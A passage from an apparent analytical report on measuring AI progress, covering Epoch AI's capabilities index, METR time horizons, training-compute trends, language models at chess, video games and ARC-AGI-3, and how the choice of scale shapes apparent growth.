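Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points, so the slope is about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 16 points a year after. The table combines Epoch AI's values up to June 2026 with two later ones.

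| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
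| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6. The index rose steadily over that period, by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI separately dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, which agrees with Ho and colleagues.

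Reasoning models can't be the only cause of that acceleration, because it started about five months before they appeared. The scores of ordinary models also began to rise faster. They rose almost not at all between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but gained 10 points, or 11 a year, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year is an average over both periods. The gain in the earlier period is uncertain because the interval around GPT-4's score spans nine points.

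Astra's score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Fable 5.2's from Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts based on Epoch AI's data. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150. The average increase from GPT-5 to Astra is about 15 points a year, which continues the trend, and from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 it is about 19. A single model can't establish a steeper trend, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 14 points a year.

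Comparisons between editions of the index also need some care because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. The score for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has fallen from 154.0 to 153.1. Globaia's chart starts with GPT-4 at 122, four points below the value in the table.

### What a single number leaves out

A model can lead the index without leading in every subject. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics tests but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in older models. The Claude models they studied did better on coding tests than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

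The index also depends on the supply of hard tests. When a test is new, most models score close to zero, and the method tends to overestimate its difficulty. Many scores come from the developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but these don't prevent developers from training for the tests.

Most of the tests consist of short questions with answers that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

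### How METR measures task length

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with a more concrete unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR arrives at it as follows:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'.
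2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. A model attempts the same tasks several times, and METR scores each attempt.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis.
5. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

For a task that takes a person time t, and a model with horizon h, the fitted curve is

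chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the same one Ho and colleagues use for tests, but difficulty is now the logarithm of the time a human takes.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.6, which implies that the model should complete about 30% of tasks that take a person 48 hours and fail about one in five that take an hour. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for a day and a half of work. The 12 hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

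### Doubling times from seven months to three

In early 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, which uses more tasks. Most models' horizons stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the estimated recent trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
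| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| From 2019, version 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last two rows differ so much mainly because of one flat year. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings longer, which means one doubling every 141 days counting from GPT-4, or every 94 days counting from Claude 3 Opus. The index was also flat over those 12 months, so the pause was probably real rather than an artifact of METR's tasks.

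It is unclear from these data alone whether the flat year belongs in the trend. A trend measured from 2024 starts at the end of a pause and therefore gives the fastest rate available. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new estimates, gives another rate of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024 and estimates it at only 40%.

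The index and the time horizon show roughly the same recent pace of progress. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every four months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of around five months in their text, but the calculation in their footnote, based on 0.55 units a year, gives about four.

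In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14½ hours to about 12. That drop is roughly a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 131-day rate, so the correction hardly affects the long-run trend. It matters more for comparisons between recent models.

### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

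METR states on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models reached that limit in spring 2026. Globaia puts the best time horizon in April at roughly 17 hours and the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days.

The task set has too few long tasks. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, METR has to infer the task length at which it would succeed half the time from the few long tasks and from the shape of the curve at shorter lengths.

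Because the curve is so shallow, a small error in the measured success rate causes a large error in the horizon. Suppose β is 0.6, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measures a success rate of 50% on 16-hour tasks when the true rate is 55%. METR would report a horizon of 16 hours, but the true horizon would be about 22 hours. An error of five percentage points is easy to make when there are few tasks, and a few faulty tasks could also cause one.

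Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR has to pay skilled people to spend several days on each one, and it needs enough tasks to fill in the curve. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Time horizons outside software

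METR's main measurements cover software and research tasks, where models are unusually strong. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used existing tests to estimate time horizons for other kinds of work, often with only rough figures for how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
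| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | Doubling about every 20 months |

Other domains therefore show trends similar to the one in software, but their horizons differ in length. The horizon for computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts it about two years behind at a doubling time of four months. Self-driving, the domain least like a language test, improved at only a fraction of the rate.

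METR treats each of these estimates as noisy. Many tests contain tasks of similar length, so they give little information about how success falls as tasks get longer. METR also doubts that the measure makes sense for questions about videos, because a question about a long video can be as easy as one about a short clip.

### Growth of training compute

All these trends depend on rapid growth in inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing tenfold in about 17 months. The total increase over the period is about 10,000-fold.

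Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured rate.

The index rose 14 points a year while compute grew fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The apparent return is therefore 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. As with the chess regression, this figure includes all the gains from better methods as well as those from compute.

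Ho and colleagues separated the two effects with their comparison of Meta's models. At fixed methods, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, or 9 index points:

| Source of the gain | Index points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Compute: 9.2 points per step × 0.7 steps a year | 6.4 |
| Better methods at fixed compute | 7.1 |
| Sum | 13.5 |

The two sources add up to about the observed rise and seem to contribute about equally. But compute's estimated contribution ranges from about 5 to 8 points a year, depending on which generation of Meta's models the slope comes from.

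Epoch AI's later scores give an even wider range of estimates for how much compute raises scores. Llama 2's largest model has ten times as many parameters as its smallest, so it took about ten times the compute to train on the same text, and it scores 15 points higher. Llama 3.1's largest model took 50 times the compute of its smallest and scores 14 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. On these figures, growth in compute adds between 6 and 11 points a year, but the smaller Llama 2 models' scores have margins of error of around 10 points.

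When methods are held fixed, ability on the index therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as Elo ratings do in board games. The fivefold growth applies to the largest models but not to every model that sets a record. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute.

Time horizons have grown faster than training compute in recent years. Compute doubles about every 158 days, while the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 158/131, or 1.2. The exponent is 1.8 since 2024, but only 0.8 for the whole series since 2019, when the horizon grew more slowly than compute. All three exponents include the effects of better methods and of longer reasoning when the models are used.

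### A faster pace at Anthropic

New measurements of Anthropic's models show progress speeding up without faster growth in compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes unreleased models, scored on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Globaia, those scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

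METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As of October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers working with AI. That judgement is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The evidence for a general acceleration is weaker. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025, in which case some of its rapid gains came from catching up. Alternatively, other companies' earlier models may have been better tuned to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. Results from public models aren't yet enough to settle the question, because the strongest evidence of a faster pace comes from models that only Anthropic and METR could test.

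## General-purpose language models playing chess and video games

Chess engines play only chess, and each Atari agent learned a single game. Language models are not specialised in this way, but they can play the same games from text descriptions of the position or pictures of the screen. Their results help show whether a trend depends on the game or on the method used to play it. If it depended on the game alone, general-purpose models should gain about as much chess strength from computing power as chess programs did.

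### Illegal moves

A chess engine chooses from a list of legal moves that it generates, whereas a language model writes its move as text and can try to move a piece that is no longer on the board. The Spectator recalled in August 2025 that ChatGPT had made a string of blunders and illegal moves in 2022.

In March 2024, the project *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave several models the same 1,000 puzzles, with each board written as a short line of text. A forum post, *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve*, reproduces the results:

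| Model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9% | 83.2% |

Illegal moves account for much of the difference between models. GPT-4 Turbo solved ten times as many puzzles as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when only legal answers are counted, it was right 27% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 7%, less than a fourfold difference. Even GPT-4 Turbo made illegal moves 16% of the time. At that rate, a model would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one.

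Newer models did not always play better. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, was unusually good at chess. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got the newer GPT-4o to play almost as well. The most helpful changes to the prompt were adding three examples of correct answers and making the model repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. Willison saw no sign that other companies' models were good at chess, and he attributes the difference to OpenAI's training data. Before Dynomight changed the prompt, a chart of chess strength by release date would have shown a decline at GPT-4o.

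### What reasoning adds

Saplin had language models play chess against a program that picks legal moves at random, which is about the weakest opponent possible. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the study that grew out of this idea, 35 models scored 0% against the random player on a measure of wins and losses. Most of these failures probably came from illegal moves or unreadable answers, since a random player can hardly outplay anyone. Reasoning models did best, while the others struggled to score above 50%.

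Against a real chess engine, the best model reached a Chess.com rating of 758, about the level of an average online player. According to AI Impacts' rough history, dedicated chess programs reached 800 points in 1957, although the two rating scales may not match. The study that tested the models also reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, so skill at mathematics had not carried over to chess.

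*ChessArena* (2026) reports similar results from more than 800 games by 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to random play. An earlier version, *ChessArena* (2025), found that several models chose illegal moves more than 5% of the time even when the prompt listed every legal one. Models played much worse when they were not allowed to write out their reasoning. The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models.

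Kaggle, Google's competition site, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with an eight-model knockout chess tournament, which o3 won, Chessdom reports. Kaggle based its separate ranking on at least 40 games between each pair of models, with text input, no tools and no check on whether moves were legal. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings, well above the Gemini 2.5 models. Because all the games are between language models, the ratings show the models' relative strength but not how they would do against a person or a chess engine.

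Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Epoch AI also gave 20 puzzles each to five players rated between 1700 and 2400, who solved between 40% and 75%. With so few puzzles per person, a score can easily be off by 20 percentage points. Models scored 5.4 points lower on the players' puzzles than on the full set, so those puzzles were harder than average. The best model was therefore probably weaker than most of these players at finding the best move.

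An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their text allowance without submitting a move. Epoch AI then changed the test so that a model has to answer when its allowance runs out, and reran every model it could. The new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable with them.

### A transformer that plays at grandmaster level

The transformer design does not hold language models back at chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), DeepMind took positions from 10 million human games, used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, a network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without examining any replies. The largest networks played at grandmaster level against people.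 They also did well in positions that were not in the training data, so they had not simply memorised Stockfish's estimates.

DeepMind's network doesn't search during play, but it was trained on positions that Stockfish had labelled by searching. This moves compute from play to training, as in Jones's experiments with Hex. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another chess transformer, which its developers optimised for playing strength rather than for copying a search. Researchers have also trained transformers only on records of moves, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). This is closer to how language models are trained, with chess games scattered through the training text.

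General-purpose language models are much weaker at chess than engines. Stockfish's rating had passed 3,700 by August 2025, about 2,900 points above the best result in *LLM CHESS*. Under the Elo formula, a language model that far behind would score about one point in 20 million games. The two ratings come from different scales, so the gap could be several hundred points larger or smaller, and newer models are probably stronger. But even if the model gained 1,000 points, it would score about one point in 70,000 games.

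A shortage of compute can't explain this gap. At 10,000 tokens per move, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to choose a move. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second. Even if each position took 10,000 operations, a three-minute search would use only about a quarter as many operations as the language model. The line relating ratings to compute therefore describes chess programs, and a system built in another way can fall thousands of points below it.

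### Video games from the screen

Video games add problems that chess in text form avoids, such as reading the screen and reacting in time. *BALROG* (2024) tested models on six games without training them or showing them examples. The models did reasonably well on the easier games but were far from solving NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Their scores fell when they received images as well as text.

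*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten popular video games from the 1990s. The models received only the screen images and a short description of the goals and controls. The best ones completed 0.48% of the test. One major obstacle was speed, because the game kept running while the model worked out its next action. In a version that paused the game for each reply, the best score rose only to 1.6%, so slow replies were far from the only problem.

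A year later, models were finishing whole games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 also completed the game from screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have learned the game from published guides.

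These runs show a large improvement since 2025, but they don't measure its rate. Pokémon's battles are turn-based, unlike those in a real-time action game. Finishing a game is also a yes-or-no result, so a second model that finishes it may be much better or slightly worse than the first. Measuring a trend would require a common measure, such as the number of actions each model needed, and the same supporting software for every run.

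### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that fixed sets of questions had become vulnerable to developers training models on similar material. The new games are meant to be unlike anything in the training data.

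Scores depend on both the levels completed and the number of actions a player needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

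A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the model the current screen, returns the model's action to the game, and controls what the model can see of its earlier turns. ARC Prize publishes results for two harnesses. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with the revised launch score from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) and later scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

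| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why the harness matters so much

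An Atari agent learns by adjusting its network during training. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so anything it discovers about a game has to be included in its input on the next turn. If the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, leaves that information out, the model has to work out the game from the beginning.

OpenAI found this problem when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then ran the public games while keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

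The Provider Adapter harness makes the same two changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
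| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. Extra reasoning helped greatly when the model had to reconstruct the game each turn, but hardly at all when it could build on earlier work. Scores with the adapter were also so close to the maximum that extra reasoning could add little.

Only the Standard scores can be compared over time, because they all come from models playing through the same minimal interface. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the gap reflects both a better model and a better memory. That comparison spread widely in September, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had published it too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists both kinds of score in one column, so readers can easily make the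 same mistake.

Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 55 points higher on the Standard harness. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier for it than the semi-private games in the official test. Under roughly similar conditions, Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, more than 60 points higher.

OpenAI objects that the Standard harness doesn't reflect how people use its models, because it trains them to keep their earlier reasoning. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether the harness used an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Claude. If it did, part of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 comes from the interface. The adapter adds 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon but only 17 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the Standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'. It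 is still the better choice for measuring a trend, but it gives a poor ranking of what models can do in practice.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. MEME, the efficient Atari agent, needed about 900 times as much play as the human tester had. The games are too different for a direct comparison. Astra had also already been trained on a vast amount of text, which is probably why it can learn a new game in so few actions.

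### Are the series long enough?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores span less than eight months, which is too short to show the shape of the trend. When scores were near zero, the test could barely rank models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best Standard score then rose steeply, and its growth has slowed as it approaches 100%. Any steady rise in ability would produce this S-curve, as would many uneven ones.

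ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose more gradually than the official records suggest. The record went from 7.8% to 30.2% within 15 days in July, but The Decoder reports, citing ARC Prize, that Anthropic's Fable models had scored around 20%. The official list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

The chess results cover a longer period, from 2022 to 2026, but they come from separate tests with different puzzles, opponents and prompts. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes existing chess tests of language models as ad hoc and narrow, which makes it hard to measure how understanding changes with a model's size or training. The Game Arena could eventually provide a proper trend if old models keep playing new ones, as old and new programs do on the Swedish chess list. Adding a few engines of known strength would make its ratings comparable with those of chess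 programs.

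## How the choice of scale changes the shape

The shape of a rising curve depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Suppose a program scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years, which is linear growth. If we raise 10 to the power of each score, we get 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which is exponential growth. If we instead take the base-10 logarithm of each original score, we get 0, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60, and progress appears to slow. All three scales rank the years in the same order, so calling progress "exponential" means little without a justification for the scale.

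### Felten's straight line

In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record to argue against an "intelligence explosion" in a post on Princeton CITP's blog. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted such an explosion because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. Felten pointed out that hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially while chess ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, intelligence might improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it would have grown roughly as T × log T, barely faster than linear.

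Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In his reply on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten called the exponentiated rating ExpElo, which is the same quantity as playing strength. He pointed out that any measure can be rescaled this way, so the question is which one best captures what we mean by skill. He defended Elo by citing its official use and the US Chess Federation's skill classes, which are each 200 points wide.

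Chess rating classes show that Elo is convenient for sorting people, but that is a weak reason to prefer it for measuring AI progress. Decibels are also convenient for measuring sound, but because the scale is logarithmic, a rise of 10 decibels is a tenfold rise in power.

Another reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank players by skill, so the growth of any number we assign them is arbitrary. But game results contain more than a ranking. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, Elo predicts that A will score 76% against C, and a match can test this. We can therefore use results to check whether the ratings are spaced correctly, but not to decide whether to express the spacing as differences (Elo) or as ratios (strength).

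Felten put the growth of computing power at 60% a year and the rise in chess ratings at about 50 points a year. At those rates, over 30 years, computing power would grow 1.3-million-fold and ratings would rise by 1,500 points, which makes the programs about 5,600 times as strong. The critics are right that strength grew exponentially, but it grew by 33% a year, much less than computing power, as Felten said.

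Whether strength grows more slowly than compute depends on what counts as a contest. Suppose two players keep playing pairs of games until one of them wins both games of a pair. Ignoring draws, a player who wins ten single games for each loss would win 100 of these longer contests for each loss. Every rating gap would double, so the historical chess slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute would become 484, and the exponent for strength would rise from 0.6 to 1.2. Strength would then have grown faster than compute, even though the players play no differently. Elo would still be linear in time, and strength would still be exponential.

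Felten's conclusion about intelligence depends just as much on the scale. Exponentiating T × log T gives T^T, which outgrows every exponential, so the same hypothetical machines improve barely faster than linearly on one scale and faster than exponentially on the other. The argument can't support or rule out an explosion without a quantity that has its own units, such as the number of months each generation of machines takes to design the next.

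### A linear index and an exponential task length

Language models give the same pair of shapes. Their capability index has risen roughly linearly, and the length of task they can complete has risen exponentially. Ho and colleagues found a formula that connects the two. They took about 60% of the models for which METR had published time horizons, fitted a line between ability C and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the remaining models:

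time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's ability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. Each increase of 0.19 in ability doubles the horizon. If ability rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon grows by a fixed factor each year, so the linear and exponential trends describe the same progress. The fit is good (R² = 0.85), but individual tests predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62.

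The formula also gives a rough estimate of how compute alone affects task length. If methods stay fixed, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, which multiplies the horizon by about 4.2. The horizon then grows as compute to the power of 0.6, half the exponent of 1.2 that fits the record since 2023.

METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing the relation to be curved. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curved fit predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line on all 12 measures,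 mostly because it described models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes better.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own measure of ability, rescaled to minutes. The two match almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons match the corrected ones. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability labelled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relation could bend again for tasks longer than those METR has now. Changing the tasks can also affect the trend directly. METR thinks the tasks it added in January 2026 probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so that the new estimates follow a slightly different trend.

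The scale also affects which curve seems to fit best. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% error is 18 minutes on a three-hour horizon and 24 seconds on a four-minute one, so after squaring, the error on the longer horizon counts about 2,000 times as much. The few recent models with the longest horizons therefore determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

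An S-curve is steepest at half its maximum. The leading models had horizons of roughly one to two hours in mid-2025, so the fitted curve should level off at four hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Ge and colleagues had said they were only showing that the exponential forecast was fragile, not making one of their own. They also proposed a more complicated version that multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by one for reasoning, which is steepest in June 2026. That version is harder to test because METR's horizons are unreliable above 16 hours.

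Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also found that conclusions about the shape of growth are fragile, because four different curves fitted the existing data equally well, including one that levels off and one that grows faster than exponentially.

### Fifty steps without a mistake

The same improvement can look steady, sudden or nearly finished, depending on what we measure. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^50. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 61%.

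Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

The same arithmetic applies to Felten's second argument, that chess ratings must soon level off on any scale as programs approach perfect play. He imagined a player who faces a perfect opponent, makes 50 moves per game, loses after any mistake and otherwise draws. The table combines the two examples.

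| Accuracy per step or move | Success on 50 steps | Steps completed half the time | Elo points below perfect play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 | 1,035 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 | 145 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 | 17 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 6,931 | 2 |

Mistakes become ten times rarer with each row. The success rate rises sharply and then levels off, the number of steps grows exponentially, and the chess rating gains 890 points, then 128, then 15. Felten is right that both Elo and ExpElo must flatten, but the number of moves between mistakes could keep growing exponentially even after they do.

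Real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but Qwen3-32B, which was nearly perfect on the first step, had made an error in more than half of its runs by step 15. Accuracy fell during a run partly because earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. The formula can also underestimate how well models do, because it doesn't account for a model noticing and correcting a mistake.

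### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A success rate that jumps from near zero to 61% can look like a new ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³. In another test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the design change they had suggested, after training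 with about eight times as much compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued instead that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An addition problem usually counts as right only if every digit is right, which makes it a small version of the 50-step task. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers scored the digits instead, larger models got more of the sequence right, with no sudden jump.

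Wei and colleagues had already considered whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the jumps. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores had not moved. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long series of steps right.

Later work supports both sides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. With it, researchers could use small models to predict how often a larger one would solve a given problem. This favours Schaeffer and colleagues, because the ability was already growing before the usual score could detect it.

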